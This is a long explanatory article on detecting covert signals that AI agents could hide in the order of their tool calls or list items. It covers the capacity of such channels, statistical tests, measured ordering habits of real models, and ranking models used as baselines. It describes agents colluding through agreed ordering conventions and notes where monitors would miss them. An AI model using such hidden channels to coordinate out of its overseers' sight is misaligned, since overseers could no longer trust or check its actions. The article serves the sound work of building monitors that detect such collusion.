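# Detecting signals hidden in the order of an AI agent's actions and lists

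## What is an order signal, and what can a monitor see of it?

An order signal is information that an AI agent deliberately puts into the order of its actions, or of the items in a list, for another agent to read. For example, an agent that buys parts for a company may have to ask five suppliers for a price. It can ask them in any order and get the same five quotes. If a second agent can see the queries as they go out, and the two have agreed beforehand what each order means, the buyer can send it a message with every round of queries, even though each individual query is an ordinary request to an approved supplier.

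An ordering, or permutation, is one arrangement of a set of distinct items or actions. The sender is the agent that chooses the ordering, and the partner is the agent that reads it. The monitor is the person or system that observes the orderings and must decide whether they carry a signal.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes nearly this situation. Agents of competing firms bid on one procurement platform and use a shared convention about phrasing, timing or query order to pass the few bits they need to settle who wins. The paper frames the problem and proposes a detector and an experiment, but its result figures are placeholders, so it provides no evidence yet of how well detection works. Few researchers have tested order signals in AI agents directly, and most of the evidence comes from computer networks, web pages and the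 statistics of rankings.

### Where the problem came from, and why ordinary logs miss it

*Permutation Encoding for Text Steganography* (Montañez, 2021) traces the idea of storing information in permutations back to at least 1965. Network researchers took it up because packets, the small units in which data travels, often carry sequence numbers, so a sender can shuffle them and the receiver can still restore the original order. *Protocol-independent Detection of "Messaging Ordering" Network Covert Channels* (Wendzel, 2019) points out that this is difficult for a defender because the packets' content looks normal, and the shuffling can too, since packets in ordinary traffic also arrive out of order.

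Messages can also be hidden in the order of attributes in a web page's HTML tags. A tag can have several attributes, such as a link's address and colour, and the browser ignores their order. Polak and Kotulski (2010) report in *Sending Hidden Data Through WWW Pages* that a free program for hiding messages this way had existed since 2003. Montañez applies the idea to plain text, using a fictional gang boss in prison who hides messages in the order of a list of his fifteen favourite gangster films. His letters pass inspection because the list looks harmless.

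An inspector who reads each film title, packet or query for suspicious content will find nothing in any of these cases. The monitor needs the order of the items as the partner could see it. A log that records only which actions an agent took doesn't provide this, because five queries to five approved suppliers produce the same tally in any order. A monitor can also easily lose the order by accident. A database may sort its entries by supplier name, or the log may list calls in the order they finished while the partner saw the order in which they started.

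### How much an ordering can carry

The buyer can pick any of five suppliers first, any of the remaining four second, and so on, which makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orderings. For n items, the number of orderings is the corresponding product, n! ("n factorial"). A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and a choice among N alternatives conveys at most log₂ N bits, so the order of n items can carry at most log₂(n!) bits.

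| Items | Orderings | Most bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 120 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |

The maximum number of bits that an order can carry grows faster than the length of the list. Five items can carry about 1.4 bits each, and ten items about 2.2 bits each. Montañez estimates that the order of ten items can encode only about four characters of text, using an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. But two agents that have already agreed on a plan may need to send only a yes or a no, which takes two items, and they can send longer messages by using more lists. In Wendzel's worked example from network traffic, a transfer of 2,000 packets could carry 2,292.5 bits, or just over 286 bytes, if the sender can freely order the packets within each group of four. Groups of five would raise this to 345 bytes.

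A sender reaches the ceiling only by using every ordering equally often. The partner must also know the canonical order. This is an agreed starting order, such as alphabetical, from which the sender and partner number all the other orderings. The monitor can do the counting without knowing the canonical order.

### Free order and forced order

Most tasks leave only part of the order open. Suppose supplier B's form requires supplier A's quote, so the buyer has to query A before B. Swapping A and B turns each ordering that breaks this rule into one that follows it, and vice versa, so the rule removes exactly half of the 120 orderings. The sender can then send one bit less, 5.9 instead of 6.9. If A must come first of all, only 4! = 24 orderings remain, or 4.6 bits. Free order is whatever remains open after the monitor accounts for all such rules.

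When some actions must come before others, their order can carry very little hidden information. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies the action records of AI agents that set up cloud computing services, with the aim of running such tasks more cheaply. In one example, the agent must first create a private network. It then creates a switch and a security group in either order, authorises the security group at some point after creating it, and launches the server last. Only three of the 120 possible orderings of these five actions respect the dependencies, so the order can carry about 1.6 bits. A monitor that counted all 120 orderings would put the capacity at 6.9 bits, more than four times the actual figure.

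Mathematicians call the orderings that obey a set of precedence rules its linear extensions. A computer can list them all for five or ten actions. For long tasks with complicated rules, even counting them is hard, because exact counting belongs to a class of problems (#P-complete) for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The standard algorithm takes time that grows roughly as 2ⁿ for n actions. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2^n* (Oka, 2026) reduces this to about 1.791ⁿ. For 30 actions, ignoring smaller factors, that cuts the work from about a billion steps to about 40 million, but each further action still multiplies it by nearly 1.8.

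Limiting how far an item can move also reduces the number of possible orderings. Chakinala, Kumarasubramanian and colleagues analyse this for network packets, where holding a packet back delays its delivery, in *Steganographic Communication in Ordered Channels*. If no packet can move more than one place, five packets have eight possible orderings instead of 120, and ten packets have 89 instead of 3.6 million. The same counts would apply to an agent that must work down a list and can move each item by at most one place.

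Where the rules are not written down, the monitor has to infer them from past runs. If an agent always creates the switch before the security group, its record looks the same whether the task requires that order or the agent merely has an ordering habit, a regular but harmless tendency to prefer some orderings to others. Li and colleagues' method can recognise that two actions are free to occur in either order only when the records show both orders. Across six cloud tasks, the method's score for recovering the true rules (1 is perfect) was 0.41 when the records showed 80% of the free pairs in both orders, and 0.87 when they showed 90%. A monitor that mistakes a habit for a rule will overlook a pair of actions whose order could carry a signal, and one that misses a rule will assume the agent chose an order that the task required.

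### The monitor's problem as a statistical test

The monitor usually cannot read the message. It has the orderings, some knowledge of the task, and a reference distribution, which is its estimate of how probable each ordering is when the agent sends no signal. Ghanem treats detecting covert coordination as a hypothesis test, and the same approach works well for orderings. The null hypothesis, which the monitor keeps until there is enough evidence to reject it, is that the orderings come from the reference distribution. The alternative is that they come from a different distribution produced by the signal.

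Suppose that in signal-free runs the buyer queries its five suppliers in alphabetical order half the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the other 119 orderings. Suppose also that it uses all 120 orderings equally often when signaling to its partner.

The entropy of ordering is the average unpredictability of the agent's orderings, in bits. An agent that always used alphabetical order would have an entropy of zero, and one that used all 120 orderings equally often would have 6.9 bits. The buyer, which uses alphabetical order half the time, has about 4.4 bits.

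Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how different two distributions are, as the average evidence from one observation. For each list, the monitor divides its probability under the signal by its probability under the reference. A non-alphabetical list is 1.98 times as probable under the signal, and the alphabetical list is 60 times less probable. Taking log₂ of these ratios and averaging over a signalling buyer's lists gives a divergence of 0.93 bits per list, so on average each list nearly doubles the odds in favour of a signal. If the divergence were zero, the two distributions would be identical and no number of lists could tell them apart. The measure is not symmetric. Averaged over an innocent buyer's lists, the evidence for innocence is 2.46 bits per list, because alphabetical lists are common from an innocent buyer and rare from a signalling one.

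A test also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Its false-positive rate is the share of signal-free cases it flags, and its power is the share of signal-carrying cases it flags. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor that checks 1,000 signal-free cases will raise about ten false alarms on average. At a power of 80%, it misses one signal in five.

Polak and Kotulski's web-page detector shows the trade-off between avoiding false alarms and catching smaller messages. For every pair of attributes, it finds which order is more common on the page, then measures the share of pairs that break that order. That share was below 5% on most untouched pages but reached 20% on one big news portal, which Polak and Kotulski attribute to the many people who write such pages. With a threshold of 21%, the detector flagged no untouched page and caught hidden messages once they filled a little over 40%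 of the page's capacity. A threshold of 15% caught messages that filled 30%, but it would also have flagged the portal.

Ghanem's design first fixes the false-positive rate at 1% or 0.1%, then sets the threshold from control episodes, which are runs presumed to be free of signals. This sequence is practical because a monitor can collect such runs, whereas the test's power depends on a signal the monitor has never seen.

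### One list, or many lists by the same agent

A single list from the half-alphabetical buyer provides almost no evidence. A monitor that flags every non-alphabetical list would catch 99% of signals, but it would also flag half of all innocent runs. If its false-positive rate must stay at about 1%, it can catch at most about 2% of signals, because no list is more than 1.98 times as probable with the signal as without it. Under this reference distribution, all non-alphabetical orders are equally probable, including ones that may look contrived, such as E, B, D, A, C.

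A monitor can detect the signal far more reliably from ten lists by the same buyer. An innocent buyer should put about five of the ten in alphabetical order. If the monitor raises the alarm when at most one is alphabetical, it flags 1.1% of innocent buyers and 99.7% of signalling ones. Its power has risen from 2% to nearly 100%, while the habit, the sender and the false-positive rate are essentially unchanged.

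The calculation assumes that the ten choices are independent. If the buyer tends to reuse its previous ordering, ten lists provide less evidence than ten independent choices would. The lists also have to come from one agent doing comparable work. If ten agents each supplied one list and only one agent was signalling, its list would barely change the count. The sender in the example is also crude, because it ignores the buyer's habit. Denamganaï (2026) notes in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* that a monitor reading only the messages cannot do better than chance against a secure code.

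Even against the crude sender, the result depends on the monitor's assumption that the buyer uses alphabetical order in half of its runs. If the innocent buyer did so in only 20% of its runs, the same ten-list rule would flag it 38% of the time.

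## How do AI agents order things when they have nothing to hide?

The buyer's alphabetical habit is a made-up example. With a real agent, the monitor has to measure how often each ordering occurs. Several researchers have run the same agents on the same tasks many times, mostly to find out how reliable the agents are. These agents had no partner to signal to, so the variation between runs comes from the task, the model and chance.

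### How often an agent repeats its own sequence of tool calls

An agent built on a large language model acts by calling tools, which are functions that do things like search an inbox or create a calendar event. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, running each model ten times on each task, for 1,140 runs in all. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model.

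Yagubyan compares runs with a score called tool sequence similarity. For two runs, it takes the names of the tools in the order the agent called them and finds the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. The score is then

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer sequence).

Ten runs make 45 pairs, and the score for a task is the average over these pairs. It equals 1 only if every run called the same tools in the same order. Across all models and tasks, the mean score was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 0.90.

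| Model | Tool sequence similarity | Distinct sequences in ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 3.3 |

The five commercial models had similar scores, and only Llama, whose weights anyone can download, differed clearly. The average was 0.89 on the clearer tasks but fell to 0.79 on vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", where Llama dropped to 0.54.

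When two runs differed, the first difference fell within the first two steps 60% of the time. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, which left few later steps where a first difference could appear. Yagubyan suggests that a reliability monitor could check only the first two calls against a reference run. A monitor looking for order signals would miss a good deal if it did the same. The first two of the buyer's five queries can be any of 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs, which can carry 4.3 bits, and the order of the remaining three can carry another 2.6 bits.

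### Why the score says little about free order

Tool sequence similarity falls both when an agent changes the order of its tool calls and when it chooses different tools, so a low score doesn't show that the order changed. Suppose two runs make four calls each. If the second run swaps two neighbouring calls, the edit distance is 2 and the score is 0.5. Both values are the same if the second run instead keeps the order but replaces two of the tools with different ones.

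The score can also miss a change of order completely, because it uses only the tools' names. A buyer that requests all five quotes through one tool produces the same sequence of names in all 120 orderings, so it scores a perfect 1. Similarly, in one of Yagubyan's tasks the agent has to invite every contact at a company to a demonstration, and the order of the invitations does not affect the score. The order would affect a second score, which compares the details the agent fills in at each step, such as the recipient of an email. That score averaged 0.69. Yagubyan attributes most of the variation to harmless differences in search phrases, date formats and wording, but changing the order of the recipients would also lower the score.

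Many of the tasks also gave the agent little choice of order. For example, an agent has to look up Alice's address before it can write to her, and booking a meeting at a stated time takes only one call. Some of the agreement behind the 0.87 therefore reflects the order the tasks required rather than habit.

A monitor can measure differences in order alone by comparing only runs that contain the same actions with the same details, and counting the pairs of actions that appear in a different order. The scores in use for agents don't do this. For instance, *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) describes one score based on the set of action types in a run and another based on their proportions, and neither depends on order. Its third score depends on order but also on the length of the run.

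### Newer models and other tasks

Yagubyan's models are several generations behind today's. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, includes three newer models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each of four models answered each of 200 questions ten times. The questions required facts from more than one document, and the agents had three tools to search for documents, retrieve one and submit an answer. The average number of distinct action sequences per question ranged from 2.3 to 4.2. Yagubyan, citing an earlier version of the study, gives the range as 2.0 to 4.2.

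Mehta also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. This test used only 20 questions and five runs per question.

| Model | Distinct sequences in ten runs (temperature 0.7) | In five runs at temperature 0 | In five runs at temperature 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
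| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

At temperature 0, Claude and Gemini each repeated one sequence in every run. Even at that setting, Llama produced a larger number of distinct sequences than the other three models did at 0.7.

The models also differed in how early their runs diverged. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4 to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. These are shares of questions, so they aren't directly comparable with Yagubyan's 60%, which is a share of divergences. But they suggest that early divergence is a trait of particular models.

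A reference distribution needs the frequency of each sequence, because the number of distinct sequences doesn't show how evenly the runs are spread among them. If ten runs split nine to one between two sequences, the entropy of the observed runs is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if they split evenly.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. In some tasks, the agent acted as an airline's customer-service clerk (the τ-bench benchmark). In others, it answered open-ended questions that could require web browsing and file handling (GAIA). One score measured how similar the mix of action types was from run to run. Another measured how similar the sequence was, based on the same edit-distance formula that Yagubyan used.

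On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents score between 0.77 and 0.90 for consistency in their mix of actions and between 0.58 and 0.78 for consistency in the sequence. Every agent scores lower on sequence than on mix. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" because agents choose similar types of action each time but vary the order.

The gap between the two scores doesn't establish that reading, though it may be right. Suppose one run has actions A, B and another has A, B, B. No action has changed places, but the runs score about 0.98 for mix and only 0.67 for sequence. Extra or missing steps could therefore explain part of the gap, and the published averages aren't enough to work out how much.

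Tasks with less structure produced more variation. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives GPT-5.2 scores of 0.86 for mix and 0.75 for sequence on the airline tasks. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists scores of 0.72 and 0.54 for one of the more accurate agents on the open-ended tasks. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it, but they note that runs can still differ because of rounding errors and the number of other requests the server is handling. A monitor therefore shouldn't expect identical orderings from an agent just because its temperature is zero.

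Comparing runs step by step can also mislead because, once two runs diverge, the fifth action in each may be a response to a different situation. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore matches equivalent situations across runs and compares what the agent did in each. In one example, Qwen3.8-27B played a text-based household game ten times and had to put a salt shaker on a cabinet. It began by looking around in five runs and went straight to the first countertop in the other five. Some differences continued over the next few moves, but in all ten runs it reached the second countertop and acted identically from there on. A single score for the whole task would average the roughly even choice at the start with the fixed steps at the end. A monitor would do better to score the two separately, because a swap among the fixed steps would be far more surprising.

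Agents also vary more on tasks they do badly. In Mehta's study, accuracy was 82 to 87% on questions where a model used one or two distinct sequences, and 41 to 65% where it used four or more. Yagubyan found the same association, as did Ma and colleagues, each in their own tasks. An agent that suddenly becomes less regular may therefore just be working on a harder problem.

### Word pairs and lists

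Agents also order words when they write, and their habits there come partly from human language. English speakers usually write "men and women" rather than "women and men", although both are correct. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, counted how often each order of such pairs appears in large text collections, using 75 pairs in each of eight languages. They then calculated the probability that each of six small open models assigns to each order.

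The models usually favoured the same order as people, but they matched the strength of people's preferences less well. Yang and colleagues measured the mismatch with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is lower when the match is closer. Averaged over the languages, it ranged from 0.076 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.116 for Gemma-3-4B. For every model, it was below 0.05 in Chinese and at least 0.11 in Arabic. The models did well in Chinese partly because many Chinese pairs nearly always take one order, so a model can score well just by getting the direction right.

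Human text gives a monitor a fair idea of which order an agent will favour but a poor idea of how often, so the monitor has to measure the frequencies in the agent's own output. The study concerns the probabilities of two-word phrases, so it doesn't measure how an agent would order ten items during a task.

In longer lists, models sometimes group items by theme. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 200 names of fictional cities. Nearly the whole list fell into runs with a common theme. Names 66 to 69 were Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell, one for each season, and a run of 18 names came from the video game *The Sims 4*. According to Blumer and colleagues, newer models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5 sometimes divide a list of 50 into five themed groups of ten without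 being asked. In such a list, the position of one item reveals a lot about the positions of its neighbours, so a monitor that treated each position as a separate choice would overestimate how much evidence the list contains.

Blumer and colleagues also had models choose between two options at a time. They presented each pair in both orders and used 50 wordings of the question, which gave 20,000 comparisons per set of items. With first names, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the name that came first in the question 82% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini did so only 51% of the time, showing almost no preference for either position. A model's position preference can also change with the kind of item. With the fictional cities, GPT-5 Mini chose the first option in only 39% of comparisons.

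Alphabetical order had less influence. Each model chose the alphabetically earlier first name in 50 to 59% of comparisons, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference was statistically significant. But with one of the 50 wordings, "which one would you put first?", Gemini overwhelmingly chose the alphabetically earlier name or city.

These experiments measure a choice between two options, not a complete ordering. A buyer that repeatedly decides which supplier to query next makes a similar choice, so the same preferences could affect the order of its queries, though nobody has shown that the same percentages apply.

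### When a model is supposed to be random

Evidence from related tasks suggests that telling an agent to use a random order often doesn't remove such habits. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), models wrote multiple-choice questions under explicit instructions to spread the correct answers evenly over the positions, but still strongly favoured some positions.

The most detailed measurements involve simulated coin flips. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, repeatedly asked six older models to flip 20 coins, at several temperatures. More than 94% of the sequences began with heads, compared with about 80% of those that people make up. Llama 3 began 97.4% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads, which four fair flips would produce one time in sixteen. It still did so 81.6% of the time at a temperature of 1.5, close to the point where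 the models' output broke down into random text. Its successor, Llama 3.1, splits text into units the same way but doesn't have this fixed opening, so Van Koevering and Kleinberg trace the difference to training. A monitor therefore can't assume that the next version of a model will have the same habits.

The wording of the request also affected these results, but in opposite directions for different models. Naming tails before heads in the prompt raised the share of Qwen 2's sequences that began with heads from 47% to 91%, but lowered GPT-3.5's share from 76% to 50%.

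More recent models also repeat their openings. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models' supposedly random strings repeated the same first four characters. The score was 0.534 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.206 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shuffling the characters within each string reduced the scores to 0.053 and 0.001.

These rates can't be used as estimates for shuffled lists, because an ordering uses each item exactly once, while coin flips and character strings can repeat symbols. They do show that a model's "random" output can be highly predictable, especially at the beginning.

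An agent's orderings may look more random if it shuffles with a program. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models cannot reliably draw from simple probability distributions on their own, but that the strongest ones do fairly well when they use a tool or work through the steps of a random-number generator. If the innocent buyer shuffled its suppliers with such a tool, it would use all 120 orderings about equally often, as the crude sender did. The monitor could not tell the two apart from the orderings alone and would need the log of tool calls to see where the order came from. The paper also warns about generators that always start from the same seed, the number that determines their output. With a fixed seed and the same starting list, a shuffle could return the same ordering every time.

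### What the monitor has to record

Most of these agents varied their order much less than they would have by choosing orderings evenly at random. An agent that could do three actions in any order, and picked evenly among the six orderings, would produce about five distinct orderings in ten runs on average. With five such actions, it would produce between nine and ten. Yagubyan and Mehta measured averages from 1.6 to 4.2, and their counts also include differences in which actions the agents chose. Part of this regularity arises because some actions have to come before others, so the comparison exaggerates the strength of the agents' habits. Still, a monitor that assumed every permitted ordering was equally likely would be badly wrong about most of these agents.

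This regularity exposes a crude sender, but only if the monitor knows what the agent's ordering depends on, which may be the prompt. Suppose the buyer always queries suppliers in the order its instructions list them, and a database shuffles that list daily. A monitor that sees only the queries will find all 120 orderings about equally common and estimate the entropy at 6.9 bits. If it also has the instructions, it will see that the agent follows the listed order every time, so the entropy given the prompt is zero and a single departure from that order is worth investigating. Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for the first option is a weaker tendency of the same kind.

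The monitor therefore needs each run's exact prompt, including the order of any lists in it, and the model's version and settings. In Mehta's tests, Gemini 3 Pro at first repeated the same action sequence in more than 99% of runs because the service Mehta used to access the model did not fully apply the chosen temperature. After Mehta changed a second sampling setting, the model averaged 3.2 distinct sequences in ten runs. A reference distribution built on the first batch would have made many of the later runs look abnormal, even though the model, questions and stated temperature were the same.

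## How does a monitor model an agent's normal ordering?

A frequency table is the simplest reference distribution. The monitor collects orderings from runs that it believes are free of signals, counts how often each ordering occurs, and divides by the number of runs. This requires no assumptions about the agent's habits, and it works for short lists. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) uses a set of 1,256 rankings of four Netflix items, in which all 24 possible orderings occur. But another set in the paper, 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, contains 4,926 different orderings, so nearly every count in its frequency table would be zero or one.

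Eight items have 40,320 possible orderings. If a monitor counts how often each one occurs in 1,000 runs, at least 39,320 will have a count of zero. The monitor can't treat those orderings as impossible, because it would then flag an innocent agent the first time it used a new one. The counts may give good estimates for the few orderings an agent uses most, but they provide almost no information about the rare ones, which a signal is likely to make more common. The monitor therefore needs a model that estimates the probability of unseen orderings from those it has seen.

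### Tables of positions and pairs

A monitor can shrink the table by counting parts of orderings. A position table records how often each item comes first, second and so on, which takes 64 cells for eight items. A pairwise precedence table records how often each item comes before each other item, which takes only 28 numbers, one for each pair.

The pairwise table for a single ordering keeps all the information in that ordering. *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* (Meilă, 2025) shows how to rebuild the ordering from the table. An item's position is one more than the number of items that come before it. Averaging the tables of many orderings loses information, because the average doesn't show which pairs were reversed in the same run.

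Either table can fail to show a strong habit that appears in the other. Suppose the buyer goes through its five suppliers alphabetically but starts at a random one, returning to A after E. Each supplier then appears in each position 20% of the time, as in a random shuffle. The pairwise table shows the habit, since A comes before B in 80% of lists. Now suppose the buyer uses A, B, C, D, E half the time and the reverse order the other half. Every pair is then split 50–50. *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (Mao and Wu, 2022) gives this kind of mixture as an example of what pairwise comparisons can't identify. The position table would show that C is always third.

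The monitor needs the probability of a whole ordering to weigh one list as evidence for or against a signal. Neither table gives this probability, so the monitor has to assume something about how the agent produces its orderings.

### The Mallows model

The Mallows model assumes that the agent has one habitual order and that other orderings become less likely the more they differ from it. It measures the difference by Kendall distance, the number of pairs of items that two orderings place in opposite order. The probability of an ordering π is

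P(π) = θ^d(π, σ) ÷ Z(θ),

where σ is the habitual order, d(π, σ) is the Kendall distance from it, and θ is the dispersion, a number from 0 to 1. Each additional reversed pair multiplies the probability by θ. At θ = 0 the agent always uses its habitual order, and at θ = 1 it uses all orderings equally often. Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1:

Z(θ) = (1 + θ) × (1 + θ + θ²) × … × (1 + θ + … + θⁿ⁻¹).

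With this formula, the monitor doesn't have to add up n! terms. Some ranking software does this for other distances, and Crispino, Mollica and Modugno (2024) note in *MSmix* that such software becomes unusable at 12 items.

Suppose a buyer usually lists suppliers alphabetically, with a dispersion of 0.3. For five suppliers, A to E, Z = 1.3 × 1.39 × 1.417 × 1.4251 = 3.65, so the buyer uses the alphabetical order with probability 1 ÷ 3.65 = 0.27. The list C, A, D, B, E reverses three pairs (A and C, B and C, B and D), so its probability is 0.3³ ÷ 3.65 = 0.007. The list E, D, C, B, A reverses all ten pairs and would occur about once in 618,000 lists.

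| Kendall distance from habitual order | Number of orderings | Share of this buyer's lists | Share of uniformly random lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 4 | 32.9% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 9 | 22.2% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 15 | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 20 | 4.4% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 22 | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| 6 to 10 | 49 | 0.5% | 40.8% |

The habitual order is the most common single ordering, but a distance of 1 is more common than a distance of 0 because four orderings are one swap away. The distance has a mean of 1.39 and a variance of 1.56, compared with 5 and 4.17 for uniformly random orderings of five items. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, 2024) gives the general formula for the mean, nθ/(1 − θ) minus the sum of iθⁱ/(1 − θⁱ) for i from 1 to n.

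The chance that a pair is reversed differs from the dispersion and falls as the two items get further apart in the habitual order. In this example, neighbours such as A and B are reversed in 0.3 ÷ 1.3 = 23% of lists, while A and E are reversed in only 2%.

To fit the model, the monitor must estimate the habitual order and the dispersion. When the lists come from one Mallows model, it can find the order by taking a majority vote on each pair of items. *Optimal Learning for Mallows Block Model* (Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and colleagues, 2019) proves that the number of lists this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. The monitor then measures the average distance of the lists from that order and picks the dispersion whose expected distance matches it. With 100 lists from the example buyer, the average distance would have a standard error of about 0.125, so the estimated dispersion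 would usually fall between 0.25 and 0.35.

### Habits that the Mallows model misses

The buyer from the earlier example, who uses alphabetical order half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other orderings, doesn't fit a Mallows model. A dispersion of about 0.17 gives the alphabetical order its correct probability of one half. But the model puts the probability of the reverse order below one in 100 million, although the buyer uses it once in 238 lists on average. A monitor relying on the model would treat a harmless reversed list as overwhelming evidence of a signal.

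Kendall distance is also a choice. If the buyer moves supplier E from last place to first, that one move reverses four pairs, so the model treats the list as it would one with four separate swaps of neighbours. *BayesMallows* (Sørensen and Crispino, 2019) provides software that fits the model with six distances, including Ulam distance, which counts the fewest items that have to move and so would count this change as 1. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) describes how to estimate the distance measure from the data. In its football rankings, large displacements were relatively common.

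The Mallows model can still be a better baseline than assuming that all orderings are equally likely. In another field, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses it to judge how much a ranking of the inputs behind a model's prediction should vary from run to run. The paper uses this baseline instead of uniformly random selections because it represents ordinary variation more realistically.

### Some choices firmer than others

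An agent may nearly always start with the same supplier but vary the order of the rest. The ordinary Mallows model can't represent this, because it treats a swap at the start and a swap at the end as equally likely. The generalised Mallows model can, because it gives each stage of the ordering its own dispersion.

The agent builds its list one item at a time. At each stage it goes down the items remaining in its habitual order and skips some number of them, s, before picking one. To produce C, A, D, B, E from the alphabetical order, the buyer skips two suppliers, then none, then one (B), then none. At stage r, the probability of skipping s items is proportional to θᵣˢ, and the probability of the whole list is the product over the stages:

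P(π) = θ₁^s₁/Z₁ × θ₂^s₂/Z₂ × … × θₙ₋₁^sₙ₋₁/Zₙ₋₁,

where Zᵣ is 1 + θᵣ + θᵣ² and so on, with one term for each item still available. If all the dispersions are equal, this is the ordinary Mallows model again.

Suppose the buyer's dispersion is 0.05 for its first pick and 0.8 for the later ones. It then starts with A about 95% of the time. The list B, A, C, D, E is one-sixteenth as likely as A, B, C, E, D, although both are one swap from the habitual order. The ordinary model with a dispersion of 0.3 gives each list a probability of 0.08.

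The additional flexibility requires estimating n − 1 dispersions instead of one. Busa-Fekete and colleagues study a compromise in which groups of items share a dispersion. All these versions still assume the agent has a single habitual order.

### Picking items by weight

The Plackett-Luce model has no habitual order. Each item has a positive weight, and the agent picks items one after another, each time with a probability equal to the item's weight divided by the total weight of the items that remain. *PLMIX* (2016) compares this to drawing from an urn without putting anything back. For items i₁, i₂, …, iₙ with weights w,

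P(i₁, i₂, …, iₙ) = w(i₁)/[w(i₁) + … + w(iₙ)] × w(i₂)/[w(i₂) + … + w(iₙ)] × … × 1.

Suppose suppliers A to E have weights 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The probability of alphabetical order is 16/31 × 8/15 × 4/7 × 2/3, or about 10%. The reverse order has a probability of about 0.01%.

The weights can represent an agent that strongly prefers A but is equally likely to put C or D first, because C and D can have equal weights. The Mallows model with a dispersion of 0.3 can't represent this, because every pair of neighbours keeps its habitual order 77% of the time.

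The Plackett-Luce model assumes that the odds of picking one item over another don't depend on which other items are available (Luce's axiom) or on what the agent has just picked. An agent that groups a list by theme, as in the lists of fictional cities that Blumer and colleagues collected, breaks this assumption. After "Springdale" and "Summerwind", the odds of "Autumnwood" are much higher than at the start.

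Fitting the weights can fail when the agent's ordering is very consistent. If A came first in every reference list, the best-fitting weight for A would be infinite, and any list that starts with another supplier would have zero probability under the model. Turner and colleagues avoid this by adding artificial comparisons between each real item and an imaginary one, which keeps every weight finite and pulls the weights slightly towards one another. A Mallows model has a similar problem when all the reference lists are identical, because the estimated dispersion is then zero.

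With any of these models, the monitor also has to choose how to label the items. If an agent follows the order of the list in its prompt, the monitor should label the suppliers by position ("first listed", "second listed" and so on) instead of by name before fitting the model.

### Agents with several routines

An agent may query suppliers alphabetically for routine orders and start with the fastest for urgent ones. A mixture model describes such an agent as a set of routines, each with its own distribution and its own share of the runs:

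P(π) = w₁P₁(π) + w₂P₂(π) + … + wₖPₖ(π),

where the shares w₁ to wₖ add up to 1. The half-alphabetical buyer is a mixture of two Mallows models. One has a dispersion of 0 and just under half the runs, and the other has a dispersion of 1 and the rest.

If the logs record which kind of order each run was for, the monitor can fit a separate model to each kind. Turner and colleagues' software can find such divisions itself by testing which recorded attributes go with different weights. When the logs don't record the routine, the usual method is the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts with a guess at the routines and calculates the probability that each routine produced each list. It then refits every routine, counting each list in proportion to those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The result can depend on the initial guess, so Crispino and colleagues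 run the algorithm from several starting points.

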